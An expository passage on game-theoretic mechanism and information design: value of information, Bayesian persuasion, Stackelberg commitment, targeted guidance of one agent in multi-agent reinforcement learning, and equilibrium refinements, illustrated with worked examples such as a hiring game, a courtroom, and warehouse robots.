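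In the card game, suppose Player 2 thinks that Player 1 has peeked with probability ε. The announcement is then right with probability (1 + ε)/2, so contradicting it pays Player 2 an average of 3(1 − ε), while copying it pays 2. If ε is below 1/3, Player 2 contradicts, and Player 1 gets $6 after peeking and $3 otherwise. If ε is above 1/3, Player 2 copies, and Player 1 gets $2 either way. Peeking therefore never makes Player 1 worse off, but Player 2's suspicion does if it exceeds 1/3.

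Neyman's result is a useful correction to the claim that information can be harmful, but it doesn't solve the designer's problem, because a regulator who publicly gives firms access to a database changes the game they are playing, and the firms' rivals will respond.

An agent can also be worse off for observing another agent's action. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, point out that in games with a first-mover advantage, seeing the first move hurts the second mover, because the first mover can choose an action knowing that the other has to adapt to it. They also note that multiple equilibria can make the value of information ambiguous. In the hiring game, for instance, letting the firm see education lowers the worker's payoff by 0, 1 or 3/2, depending on which equilibrium the players reach.

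In some kinds of game, extra information cannot hurt the player who receives it. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player's equilibrium payoff equals the most that the player can guarantee against any opponent. Extra information cannot lower this guarantee, since the player can ignore it. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extend a theorem by Marcin Pęski that compares what both players observe. If the players' signals are independent given the state, a change in the signals helps one player in every zero-sum game exactly when that player's new signal is at least as informative as the old one and the opponent's new signal is no more informative than the old one. Extra information also cannot hurt a team whose members all have the same payoff, provided that they play their best joint policy.

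Bassan and colleagues give a more general condition in *Positive value of information in games*. If, with the finer information, one feasible combination of payoffs is best for every player, then some Nash equilibrium gives those payoffs, and no equilibrium with coarser information gives any player more. The hiring game fails this condition because the worker wants a job even when lazy, and the firm wants to reject lazy workers. Revealing the worker's temperament therefore helps the firm and hurts the worker.

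### Replacing a link with a noisy signal

The designer can also partly reveal a fact by adding a chance variable S to the diagram between the fact and the decision. For example, S could be the result of the aptitude test, and the designer would choose the table P(S | temperament). If S always matches temperament, the firm in effect observes temperament directly. If S has the same distribution for both temperaments, the firm learns nothing from it. Tables between these extremes give the firm partial information.

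*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses a courtroom example to show how much a designer can gain from such a signal. The judge and the prosecutor both know that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets 1 for convicting a guilty defendant or acquitting an innocent one, and 0 otherwise, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 1/2 (at exactly 1/2 she is indifferent, and we assume she convicts). The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

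Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With one that reveals the whole truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better by designing an investigation that always reports "guilty" for a guilty defendant, and reports "guilty" with probability e for an innocent one. After that report, the probability of guilt is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7e),

which is at least 1/2 if e is at most 3/7. With e = 3/7, the judge convicts with probability 0.3 + 0.7 · 3/7 = 0.6.

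The judge knows how the investigation works and knows that half of the people she convicts are innocent, but she can't do better with the reports she gets.

No investigation can raise the probability of conviction above 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow stress that Bayes's law requires the judge's beliefs after the report to average out to her prior, 0.3, and puts no other restriction on them. She convicts only if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, and when she acquits, her belief is at least 0. The average is therefore at least 0.5 times the probability of conviction, so that probability can't exceed 0.6. The best investigation reaches this limit by leaving her certain of innocence when she acquits and only just willing to convict when she convicts.

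The judge doesn't benefit from the prosecutor's investigation. Without it, she acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. With it, she correctly convicts 30% of defendants and correctly acquits 40%, so she is still right 70% of the time. The signal can't hurt her because she is a lone decision-maker, but the prosecutor has designed it so that he gets all the benefit.

The same method works in the hiring game when only a quarter of workers are hard-working. Suppose the government hides education and introduces a free test that every hard worker and two thirds of lazy workers pass. A third of those who pass are hard-working, which is just enough for the firm to hire them. Three quarters of workers get a job, and the average worker's payoff is 15/4. With education visible and no test, the same workers go to university in the equilibrium described earlier, but the average payoff is only 1/4.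 The test does better because it is free and workers can't choose their results. When workers choose whether to get a degree, the firm has to hire graduates rarely enough that some lazy workers are willing to go without one.

These calculations assume that the designer knows the prior. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who does not, facing an experienced judge who does. The optimal signal raises the judge's belief exactly to her threshold for convicting, so even a slight overestimate of the prior can lose every conviction. If the true probability of guilt is 0.25 and the prosecutor designs the investigation for 0.3, a "guilty" report raises the judge's belief only to 7/16, and she acquits everyone. With a correctly designed investigation, she would have convicted half of the defendants. The paper looks for signals that are robust to an unfavourable prior. It finds that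 a saddle-point solution, which pairs a best signal with a worst prior, exists when there are two states and many actions, but not in general when there are two actions and many states.

### Why the designer has to commit

The prosecutor's success depends on commitment. He chooses the investigation before he knows what it will find, and must report the result whatever it is. The lecture notes *Bayesian persuasion models* (2025) contrast this with ordinary disclosure, in which someone sees the information before deciding what to reveal. They suggest mandatory accounting rules as an application, since the rules are set in advance and a manager has to publish whatever figures they produce.

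If the prosecutor could rewrite the report, he would always write "guilty". The judge would then learn nothing from it and acquit everyone, so being able to lie would reduce the prosecutor's conviction rate from 60% to zero.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a sender who is bound by an official report only with some probability, χ. In one example, a central bank reports on the state of the economy to a firm deciding how much to invest. A fully credible bank issues a report that is right three times in four, and the firm invests 2 after good news and 1 after bad. If the bank were less credible (a lower χ), its messages would persuade the firm less.

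In the courtroom example, suppose the investigation's result stands with probability χ, and otherwise the prosecutor replaces it with "guilty". An innocent defendant then gets a "guilty" report with probability χe + (1 − χ), and the judge convicts on that report only if this probability is at most 3/7. If χ = 0.8, the prosecutor can still get convictions 60% of the time by choosing an investigation that wrongly accuses fewer innocent defendants, with e = 2/7 instead of 3/7. This works until χ falls to 4/7. Below that, the judge acquits everyone, because even an investigation that never wrongly accuses anyone can't make the report believable enough. A designer may therefore lose some credibility with no effect, then lose all influence when credibility falls slightly further.

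### Several receivers

When there is more than one receiver, the designer chooses what each one sees and what each can infer about the others' messages. A public announcement is a single signal with arrows to all the receivers' decisions. With private messages, each receiver gets a separate signal, and the designer can correlate the signals in any way.

Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris simplified this problem by treating each message as a recommended action. The designer picks σ(a | θ), the probability of recommending the combination of actions a in state θ. If P(θ) is the prior, agent i is willing to follow the recommendation aᵢ when

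Σ P(θ) σ(a | θ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0 for every alternative a′ᵢ,

where the sum runs over the states and the other agents' recommended actions. When every agent is willing to follow every recommendation, the result is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. If the agents have no other information, these are exactly the outcomes that some information structure can produce in some equilibrium. The constraints are linear in σ, so the designer can find the best outcome by linear programming, without going through all possible signals.

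For example, suppose two firms each decide whether to invest. The economy is good with probability 1/4 and bad with probability 3/4. A firm that stays out gets 0. A firm that invests gets:

| | Other firm invests | Other firm stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Good economy | 2 | 1 |
| Bad economy | −1 | −2 |

The designer wants as much investment as possible. When investment is recommended, each firm is willing to invest if the other does and the probability of a good economy is at least 1/3. The designer can therefore publicly recommend investing whenever the economy is good and two thirds of the time when it is bad. Each firm then invests with probability 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4, the highest possible.

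But the same announcement has another equilibrium, in which neither firm invests. If each firm expects the other to stay out, investing pays 1/3 − 4/3 = −1. Bergemann and Morris's method gives what the designer can achieve when the agents play the designer's preferred equilibrium. Laurent Mathevet, Jacopo Perego and Ina Taneva extended information design to cases in which the designer must expect the worst equilibrium.

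With a public announcement, the designer can rule out the bad equilibrium only by making each firm willing to invest alone, which requires the probability of a good economy to be above 2/3. The designer can then recommend investing with a total probability of just under 3/8, half of what was possible before.

Private messages do better. The designer tells the first firm to invest whenever the economy is good, and in bad times with a total probability of just under 1/8. The first firm would then gain by investing even if it were alone, so it invests in every equilibrium. The designer tells the second firm to invest in all of those cases, and also in further bad times with a total probability of just under 3/16. The second firm can rely on the first to invest in the shared cases, and its expected payoff from investing is just above

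¼ · 2 − ⅛ · 1 − 3/16 · 2 = 0.

It therefore invests too, with probability almost 9/16. The expected number of investing firms is close to 15/16, compared with 3/4 under the cautious public announcement and 3/2 under the announcement that relies on the good equilibrium.

The second firm invests on weaker evidence about the economy than the first, because it can also infer from its message something about what the first firm has heard. A list of recommended actions is no longer enough to describe such a scheme, because the same recommendations can work or fail depending on what each firm thinks the other believes. Mathevet, Perego and Taneva therefore have the designer choose hierarchies of beliefs, including beliefs about beliefs, and use this approach to find an optimal scheme for an investment game in which the designer expects the worst equilibrium.

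## Fixing one agent's policy

The prosecutor in the courtroom example gained by binding himself to an investigation before he knew its result. A player can gain in the same way by committing to a policy before the others choose. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, where the player who commits is the leader and those who respond are followers. A designer can create the same situation by fixing one agent's policy and telling the others what it is.

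### Commitment as an intervention

In the mechanised graph, committing the leader to a policy π is the intervention do(Π_D¹ = π) on the leader's decision rule. If the follower knows of the commitment, this is a pre-policy intervention, which cuts the arrows into Π_D¹, and the follower plays a best response to π. If the two rules depended on each other before, the leader's rule no longer depends on the follower's, so we can find the follower's rule directly.

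Mishra and colleagues illustrate this with a game from Joshua Letchford and Vincent Conitzer. The leader chooses action T or B, and the follower chooses L or R without seeing the leader's action. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

The leader gets 1 more from T than from B, whatever the follower does. The follower therefore expects T and plays L, and the leader gets 2. If the leader publicly commits to B, the follower switches to R, and the leader gets 3. The commitment must be binding, because once the follower has settled on R, the leader could get 4 by switching to T.

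The leader can do better still by committing to a mixture. If the leader plays T with probability p, the follower expects p from L and 2(1 − p) from R, and so prefers R when p is below 2/3. As long as the follower plays R, the leader expects

4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p.

An even mix gives 3.5, and p = 2/3 gives 11/3. Above 2/3 the follower plays L, and the leader gets at most 2.

If the leader plays T with probability exactly 2/3, the follower is indifferent between L and R. She gets 11/3 if he chooses R, but only 5/3 if he chooses L. She can avoid relying on how he breaks the tie by playing T with probability 0.66, which makes R strictly better for him and still gives her 3.66.

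| Leader's policy | Follower's reply | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, without commitment | L | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Commitment to B | R | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Commitment to an even mix | R | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Commitment to T two thirds of the time | R | 11/3 | 2/3 | 13/3 |

The commitment the leader likes best leaves the follower worse off than no commitment. A designer who wants the highest total payoff should fix the leader's policy at B, which helps both players, but the leader would not choose B herself.

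If the leader commits to B in secret, the follower still plays L, and the leader gets 1. Mishra and colleagues print 2 for this case, but in their payoff table 2 is the leader's payoff for T against L, and her payoff for B against L is 1. A secret commitment cannot help a leader who starts from a Nash equilibrium, because the followers keep their equilibrium policies and, by definition, she cannot gain by changing hers alone.

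### A firm that commits to its hiring rule

The firm in the hiring game can gain from commitment too. Suppose that it publishes its hiring software and cannot change it afterwards. It hires every graduate and 61% of non-graduates. The gap between the two probabilities is 0.39, which is enough to make university worthwhile for hard workers (who need a gap of 1/5) but not for lazy ones (who need 2/5). Hard workers therefore get degrees and lazy ones don't, and the firm's average payoff is

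½ · 3 + ½ · 0.61 · (−2) = 0.89,

compared with 1/2 in every equilibrium of the original game. By moving the 61% closer to 60%, the firm can get as close as it likes to 0.9, the most that any hiring rule can earn it.

The firm must be bound to its rule here too, because once workers have sorted themselves, it would rather reject every non-graduate. The sorting would then break down for the same reason as in the original game.

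The worker averages about 3.5 under this rule, roughly the same as in the worst of the original equilibria. Total payoffs are also lower than in the no-university equilibria, about 4.4 instead of 5.5, because hard workers now get degrees, which lowers their payoff, and the firm turns some applicants away. But each type of worker now has one best choice, so the designer knows which equilibrium the town will reach.

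### The best policy to commit to

Being able to commit to a mixed policy does not hurt the leader in a two-player game. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004) show in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that the leader's possible payoffs form an interval that is at least as good as the set of her Nash equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game. In generic games, meaning those without coincidental ties between payoffs, the interval is a single number, like the 11/3 above. The result also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying.

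*Commitment to Correlated Strategies* gives an easy proof by writing the leader's problem as a single linear program. Let p(s, t) be the probability that the leader plays s while recommending t to the follower. She maximises her expected payoff subject to

Σ p(s, t) [u_F(s, t) − u_F(s, t′)] ≥ 0 for every t and t′,

where the sum runs over the leader's actions s, and u_F is the follower's payoff. The condition makes the follower willing to obey. A correlated equilibrium has to satisfy it too, along with a matching condition for the leader, who must also be willing to obey. A committed leader can ignore the second condition, so the best she can do is at least as good as any correlated equilibrium. With only one follower, she doesn't need to send recommendations. Her payoff is an average over the recommendations t, so she can commit to the mixture that goes with the best one.

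An older method solves a separate linear program for each of the follower's actions, finding the most the leader can get if the follower is to play that action. In the game above, the follower plays L only if p ≥ 2/3, which gives the leader at most 2, and R only if p ≤ 2/3, which gives her at most 11/3. She therefore chooses the solution for R. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that this method takes polynomial time in two-player games given by a payoff table, whereas no polynomial-time method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium. The problem becomes NP-hard when the follower has private information, as the worker does in the hiring game, although that game is small enough to solve by hand.

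A designer who can fix only pure policies may do much worse than one who can also fix random policies. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) proves that in non-degenerate two-player games, if a pure policy is the best commitment, then it and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. To see why, suppose that the best commitment is pure and the follower strictly prefers his reply t. If another action gave the leader a higher payoff against t, she could play it with a small probability without changing his reply, so her original policy would not have been the best. So when commitment gives the leader a higher payoff than any Nash equilibrium does, her best policy must be random.

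Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) say in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players. One reason is that two followers still play a game with each other after the leader commits, and they may settle on an equilibrium that is bad for her. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* extends its linear program to this case by letting the leader coordinate the followers through her recommendations. The two-player guarantee may therefore not hold when a designer fixes one policy in a large group.

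### When the follower sees the commitment imperfectly

All of this assumes that the follower knows the leader's policy. In 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell argued that even a little noise in what the follower observes can destroy the leader's advantage. To apply his argument to the game above, suppose the leader picks T or B, and the follower gets a report of her choice that is wrong with probability ε.

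In the only equilibrium in pure policies, the leader always plays T and the follower always plays L. The leader gets 2, as if she had no power to move first. Always playing B cannot be part of an equilibrium, however small ε is. The follower would be certain of B and attribute any report of T to error, so he would play R whatever the report. The leader could then switch to T and get 4 instead of 3. If she always plays T, the follower likewise dismisses reports of B and plays L, and she has no reason to change.

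Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that the conclusion depends on leaving out mixed equilibria. They proved that there is always a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. With an error rate of 1%, this game has three equilibria:

| Leader plays B | Follower plays R after a report of B | Follower plays R after a report of T | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
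| Never | Never | Never | 2 |
| 0.5% of the time | 51% | Never | 2.01 |
| 98% of the time | Always | 49% | 2.99 |

In the last equilibrium, the leader plays T about 2% of the time, and another 1% of the time she plays B and the report is wrong. A report of T is therefore true two times in three, which leaves the follower indifferent between L and R. He can then play L often enough after such reports to deter her from playing T more often. At error rate ε, her payoff in this equilibrium is 3 − ε/(1 − 2ε), which approaches 3 as the noise disappears. The equilibrium exists for error rates up to 25%. Above that, the reports are too unreliable for him to deter her, and only the equilibrium with a payoff of 2 remains.

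So noise doesn't have to destroy the advantage, but it adds equilibria in which the advantage is gone. Van Damme and Hurkens also offered a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the equilibrium near the Stackelberg outcome. Someone who doubts that players will randomise in exactly these proportions can still accept Bagwell's conclusion that noise destroys the advantage.

The objection is weaker against a designer who fixes the leader's rule from outside. Bagwell's follower ignores the report because he thinks he knows what a free leader would do. A follower who knows that the leader's rule is fixed at B can also ignore the report, but he will then play R, as the designer wants. He needs to believe that the intervention took place, but he doesn't have to be certain. If he has no report and thinks that the leader is bound to B with probability k, and is otherwise free and plays T, he prefers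 R as long as k is above 1/3.

A mixed commitment is harder to make known than a pure one, because no single action reveals it. Suppose the follower watches 100 of the leader's past actions, takes the observed share of T as her policy, and plays L if that share is above 2/3. If she plays T two thirds of the time, he will overestimate the share and play L about half the time, which lowers her expected payoff from 11/3 to about 2.6. Playing T 60% of the time gives her about 3.4, since he still plays L roughly once in eleven times. The even mix, which looked inferior, gives her almost exactly 3.5. The less accurately followers can learn a policy, the further the designer should keep it from the threshold at which they switch actions.

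### Guiding one agent in a team

In the examples so far, the designer controls one agent's rule completely. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, studies teams of learning agents in which the designer influences one agent's rule without fully controlling it. A team often has several ways of coordinating, some better than others, and guiding every agent towards the same one can be impractical. At a junction, for example, it may be easier to tell one self-driving car to yield and let the others adjust.

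The method selects one agent, the target, and adds a new variable D_pre with an arrow into the target's decision, which gives that decision an extra input. A rule called the pre-policy sets D_pre based on what the target observes and a guidance signal. The target also gets an extra reward, U_sec, for following the guidance, so its payoff becomes U_task + U_sec, where U_task is the reward that the whole team shares. The other agents still get only U_task.

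The target therefore still learns its own decision rule. In terms of the four basic operations, the designer has added a variable and changed a payoff, but has not fixed the rule as a commitment would. The change is meant to affect the other agents in the same way as a commitment, because they adapt to a teammate whose behaviour has become predictable.

Liu, Wang and colleagues choose the pre-policy to maximise a causal effect. Let u* be the value of U_task + U_sec when the team achieves both the shared task and the extra goal. The effect is

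P(total = u* | guidance) − P(total = u* | no guidance),

where each probability is an average over the equilibria that the agents might reach, weighted by how likely they are to reach each one. The second term doesn't depend on the guidance, so the designer only has to maximise the first.

In an example from the paper's appendix, two logistics companies share a warehouse, and each can organise its robots to save space or to move items quickly.

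| | Company B saves space | Company B prioritises speed |
|---|---|---|
| Company A saves space | 9, 9 | 3, 6 |
| Company A prioritises speed | 6, 3 | 5, 5 |

The companies are in equilibrium if both save space or if both prioritise speed. If guidance leads A to save space, B's best reply is to save space too, and both get 9. B doesn't need to be certain that A will save space, since saving space is better for B whenever A does so with probability above 2/5. If the companies were equally likely to reach either equilibrium beforehand, the guidance raises the probability of both saving space from 1/2 to 1, a causal effect of 1/2. If that probability was already 90%, the same guidance has an effect of only 1/10. The effect therefore depends on how likely each equilibrium was beforehand, which the payoff table doesn't show.

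The paper also proves that, under a mild continuity assumption and with a closed and bounded set of options, some pre-policy maximises the effect. The best pre-policy does no harm, because the designer can always choose guidance that changes nothing. These results don't guarantee that the best pre-policy has a positive effect or that a learning algorithm will find it.

### The argument from the relevance graph

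The paper uses the relevance graph to explain why guidance should make learning easier. Without guidance, the signal that would coordinate the team has to emerge from the agents' own behaviour. The teammates' decisions affect the signal, which affects the target's payoff. The teammates' rules and the target's rule are then relevant to each other, a kind of cycle that makes separate learning unreliable.

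When the signal comes from outside, there is no path from the teammates through the signal to the target's payoff. Relevance runs only from the target to its teammates, so the target can learn first and the others can learn to respond. The paper predicts that agents who learn independently should improve with guidance, perhaps enough to match agents who train jointly.

It is less certain that the diagram fits the actual method, because the target's payoff still includes U_task, which depends on what the teammates do. If we draw those arrows, the relevance test makes the teammates' rules matter to the target again, and the cycle returns. A strong enough reward can remove the dependence in practice. In the warehouse, a bonus of more than 2 for saving space would make saving space A's best choice whatever B did. But this depends on the payoff values, and an acyclic diagram is supposed to give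 its guarantee whatever they are. Only fixing the target's rule outright is certain to remove the arrows into it.

### Experiments with particles and cards

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments. In the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, three agents move at the same time on a plane and try to cover three landmarks without colliding. The target's extra goal was to approach a particular landmark or, in a second version, the landmark farthest from its teammates.

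The other environment was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They must play the cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5, and can tell each other about their cards only by using a limited supply of hints. Good players rely on conventions. Under one convention, "5 Save", players warn a teammate who holds a 5 that nobody has hinted at, because each colour has only one 5 and the teammate might discard it. The target lost a point of extra reward whenever it gave a different hint in that situation. A second convention, "The Chop", determines which card a player should discard. Most of the Hanabi tests used two players.

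They added the method to several standard learning algorithms, some of which train agents independently and others jointly. Each result is an average over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals. The paper presents the scores as learning curves and does not state them as numbers, so only the direction of each comparison is clear:

| Guided target compared with | Shared task | Extra goal |
|---|---|---|
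| The same algorithms without guidance | Usually better | Usually better |
| Extra reward for the target, but no pre-policy | Better | Similar |
| Guidance for every agent | Similar | Better, per guided agent |
| LIIR and LAIES, which reward all agents for useful behaviour | Better | Not part of the comparison |

The results supported the prediction about independent learners. In the particle environment, guidance brought IQL, an independent algorithm, up to about the level of VDN, which trains agents jointly. In Hanabi, guided independent learners matched or beat jointly trained ones. In four-player Hanabi, the method also scored higher than both unguided learning and guiding every agent.

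Some of the comparisons favour the method. The unguided agents had no reason to follow "5 Save", so their low scores for following it don't support the paper's suggestion that they were stuck in a bad equilibrium. They may have had a different convention. LIIR and LAIES had no access to the human knowledge that the convention contains, and the experiments used only one of LAIES's two reward components, because the other needs information about all agents' actions. The advantage over unguided learning was clearest when each agent had its own neural network. When unguided agents shared one network, they often did about as well as the guided team.

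Adding noise to the agents' beliefs about the cards caused further problems in experiments that used "The Chop" as the convention. The guided team kept its advantage when the noise was present in both training and testing. With noise only in training, the team still did better at the game but followed the convention no better than unguided agents with separate networks. A small amount of noise only in testing removed the team's advantage on the convention and lowered its game score to that of unguided agents with a shared network.

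The choice of target made a modest difference. In a team with one agent five times as fast as the other two, guiding one of the slower agents worked better than guiding the fast one. The paper's explanation is that the slower agents had the most trouble coordinating with each other, so making one of them predictable helped the most. A person chose the target in advance in all the experiments.

These results concern selection among equilibria that already achieve a shared task. The theory requires that the extra goal not conflict with the task and that every equilibrium considered give the maximum U_task. The experiments on such teams measure agents' scores and how closely they followed the convention, but do not check whether any agent could gain by deviating.

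They leave open what happens when interests conflict. In the leader and follower game, guiding the leader towards B lowers her payoff, because T always gives her 1 more. The extra reward for B would have to exceed 1, and the follower would have to know about it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, even complete control of one player may not be enough. If the designer makes Alice cooperate, Bob still defects, and their total payoff falls from −4 to −5.

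### Whose policy to fix

A designer who wants a particular agent to behave differently can fix that agent's own policy or someone else's. Mishra and colleagues complain that the first option goes against the spirit of mechanism design, which is understandable, because an agent whose policy is fixed needs no incentive to act. Suppose the government wants fewer people to pay for degrees that don't make them more productive. It could forbid workers from going to university, or it could fix the firm's policy so that it hires everyone. Under the second option, a degree brings no advantage, so workers choose not to get one.

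The second option still takes the hiring decision away from the firm, even though the firm's average payoff is still 1/2. Whether this is better than dictating to workers depends partly on whom the government can supervise more easily, and auditing one firm's software is probably easier than policing every applicant. It also depends on whether the controlled agent gains. If the firm had no way to bind itself, it would gladly accept the rule that hires 61% of non-graduates, but the government would then have to stop it from breaking the rule later.

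A stronger reason to leave the target free is that it may know things the designer doesn't. Under the 61% rule, hard workers go to university and lazy ones don't, because each worker knows their own temperament. The government could not get this result by assigning workers to university, since it can't tell which ones are hard-working.

The indirect approach works only if the target's best choice depends on the policy that the designer fixes. Bob's best choice doesn't depend on Alice's policy if she has to act without seeing what he did. But suppose the designer adds an information link from Bob's decision to Alice's and fixes her policy to copy his choice. Bob now gets −1 if he cooperates and −2 if he defects, so he cooperates. Once he has cooperated, Alice would get 0 by defecting instead of −1 by cooperating, so the designer has to control her policy but can let Bob choose his own.

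## Predicting the effect when there are several equilibria

After an intervention, a game may have many equilibria, and the designer often can't tell which one the agents will play. Hammond and colleagues therefore define the answer to a question about an intervention as a set. If R is the set of rational outcomes after an intervention I, the answer to "how likely is x?" is

{ P^π(x_I) : π ∈ R },

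which contains one probability for each policy profile π in R. Questions about expected payoffs work the same way. When the government secretly sends the worker to university, the worker's expected payoff can be anything from −3/2 to 7/2. When it does so publicly, the set has one member, 7/2.

To make a prediction from a set of equilibria, the designer has to say which of them it covers. Under the secret policy, "the worker expects at least 3" is true in at least one equilibrium but not in all of them. The designer can also report the two bounds. Hammond and colleagues allow a fourth option, averaging over the equilibria after giving each a probability, but the payoffs provide no basis for choosing those probabilities.

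A claim that holds in some equilibrium is useful to a designer who can steer the agents to that equilibrium, for example by publicly recommending it. A designer who can't steer them needs a claim that holds in every equilibrium, and should first check that an equilibrium exists, because any claim about every equilibrium is automatically true when there are none. In the insurance market, no pair of prices is stable after the ban unless the firms randomise. So "customers gain in every equilibrium without randomising" and "customers lose in every equilibrium without randomising" are both true, and the regulator can't use either to predict the ban's effect.

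Observations can rule out some equilibria. Suppose a worker did not go to university, and we ask what their expected payoff would have been if the government had secretly sent them. The observation rules out the all-university equilibria. In the mixed equilibrium, two thirds of non-graduates are lazy, so a degree would cost this worker 5/3 on average, leaving an expected payoff of 10/3. In the no-university equilibria, the expected payoff is still 5q − 3/2, where q is the firm's unobserved chance of hiring a graduate, so it can be anything from −3/2 to 7/2. Hammond and colleagues give only 7/2, which by this recalculation is the top of the range.

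### Comparing the old game with the new one

To measure an effect, the designer has to compare two games, each of which may have several equilibria. Mishra and colleagues use a strong criterion for success:

lowest value in any new equilibrium ≥ highest value in any old equilibrium.

If this holds, the quantity cannot fall, whichever equilibrium the agents were playing before and whichever they play afterwards. Weaker criteria compare the worst equilibria of the two games, or the best. The public lottery for university places gives the worker 17/4, compared with 7/2, 4 or 5 in the original game, so the choice of criterion matters:

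| Requirement for the worker's payoff | Comparison | Does the lottery meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Worst new at least as good as best old | 17/4 and 5 | No |
| Worst new at least as good as worst old | 17/4 and 7/2 | Yes |
| Best new at least as good as best old | 17/4 and 5 | No |

Hiding education from the firm meets all three requirements, because the worker then gets 5 in the only equilibrium.

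A designer who knows which equilibrium the agents are playing can compare the new game with that equilibrium alone, but it is less clear how much of their behaviour will carry over. Hammond and colleagues discuss two principles for counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened under a change. One is to recalculate every decision rule as if the old behaviour had never occurred, and the other is to keep as many of the old rules as the change allows. They mostly use the first because it is simpler, but it discards useful evidence when the old behaviour is still an equilibrium. For example, if nobody in the town goes to university and the government introduces a fee for going, nobody has a reason to change.

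Mishra and colleagues illustrate the strong criterion by moving the hiring game to a town where everyone is hard-working, as both the worker and the firm know. The aim is to make the worker as likely as possible to get a job. The firm gets 3 for hiring any worker and −1 for rejecting one, so it hires every applicant it meets. There are two kinds of equilibrium:

- Nobody goes to university. The firm hires all non-graduates, and its rule for graduates can be anything. The worker gets 5.
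- Everybody goes. The firm hires all graduates, and hires non-graduates with probability at most 4/5. The worker gets 4.

The worker cannot randomise in equilibrium. If they did, the firm would meet both graduates and non-graduates and hire them all, and the worker would then strictly prefer to skip university.

The worker therefore gets a job with probability 1 in every new equilibrium, which meets the criterion. Leaving the game alone does not meet it, because the probability in the original mixed equilibrium is 17/20. Mishra and colleagues report 9/10, but a recalculation gives 9/10 for hard workers alone and 4/5 for lazy ones. The conclusion is the same with either overall figure. If we considered only equilibria in pure policies, leaving the game alone would also meet the criterion, since the worker always gets a job in those.

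The criterion is hard to meet by degrees. If a share p of workers is hard-working, with p between 1/3 and 1, the mixed equilibrium survives and the worker gets a job in it with probability

1 − 0.3(1 − p).

Even if 99% of workers were hard-working, this probability would be 0.997, and the change would still fail. Hiding education makes the probability 1, and it is more practical because a designer can rarely change people's temperaments.

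The result also depends on which quantity the designer chooses. In the all-hard-working town, the worker's payoff can be 4, which is less than the 5 in the best original equilibrium, so the same change fails the criterion for payoffs.

### Ruling out implausible equilibria

A designer can shrink the set by assuming more about the agents. Hammond and colleagues illustrate two standard refinements with an example about two warehouse robots. The first robot fulfils orders and can move quickly or slowly. It earns more by moving quickly, but sometimes breaks things. The second robot sees how the first one moves and decides whether to patrol. Patrolling lets it repair breakages, but uses energy and may get in the first robot's way. The table gives their expected payoffs, with the first robot's listed first.

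| | Second robot patrols | Second robot does not patrol |
|---|---|---|
| First robot moves quickly | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| First robot moves slowly | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

In one Nash equilibrium, the first robot moves quickly and the second patrols regardless of what it sees. Patrolling is a bad response to a slow partner, because it would give the second robot a payoff of 5 instead of 6. But the first robot never moves slowly in this equilibrium, so the bad response doesn't lower the second robot's payoff.

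Subgame perfection rules this out by requiring best responses in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that the designer can solve separately. The second robot must then patrol only when the first moves quickly. The first robot gets 2 at either speed, so it may still choose either.

Trembling-hand perfection removes this tie. It keeps only equilibria that are limits of equilibria in games where every agent makes each possible mistake with some small probability. Suppose the second robot forgets to patrol with probability ε when it should, and patrols by mistake with probability ε′ when it shouldn't. The first robot expects 2 + 2ε from moving quickly and 2 − ε′ from moving slowly, so it moves quickly. The prediction is now unique, but its total payoff is 7 instead of 8, so a refinement can remove the outcome a designer would have preferred.

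Subgame perfection can rule out more equilibria when the model reveals more subgames. In a game tree, a subgame must contain everything that follows from its starting point, and it cannot separate situations that a player cannot tell apart. In a causal game, a subgame must contain every variable whose mechanism is relevant to a decision inside it, and every variable on a directed path between two variables inside it. A causal game's diagram can therefore show that an unobserved variable is irrelevant to a decision, which a game tree does not show.

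Hammond and colleagues show this by changing the hiring game so that the firm cares about education but not temperament. The firm still can't observe temperament, so in the tree its decision after seeing a degree joins a hard worker's branch to a lazy worker's, and there are no smaller subgames. In the diagram, temperament is irrelevant to the firm once it sees education, so the firm's decision is its own subgame.

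Suppose this firm gets 3 for hiring a graduate, −2 for hiring a non-graduate and 0 for rejecting anyone. In one Nash equilibrium, the firm rejects everybody, so nobody goes to university. This equilibrium is subgame perfect in the tree but not in the diagram, because a firm that met a graduate would want to hire them. In any subgame perfect equilibrium of the diagram, the firm therefore hires graduates and every worker gets a degree.

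Neither refinement narrows the equilibria of the original hiring game. Subgame perfection doesn't help because the two decision rules are relevant to each other, so the game has no smaller subgames. Trembling-hand perfection doesn't help because it allows any pattern of small mistakes. In the no-university equilibria, the firm may reject graduates if lazy workers go to university by mistake more often than hard-working ones, and it hires them if hard-working workers make the mistake more often. Every value of q therefore remains possible, and the range is still −3/2 to 7/2.

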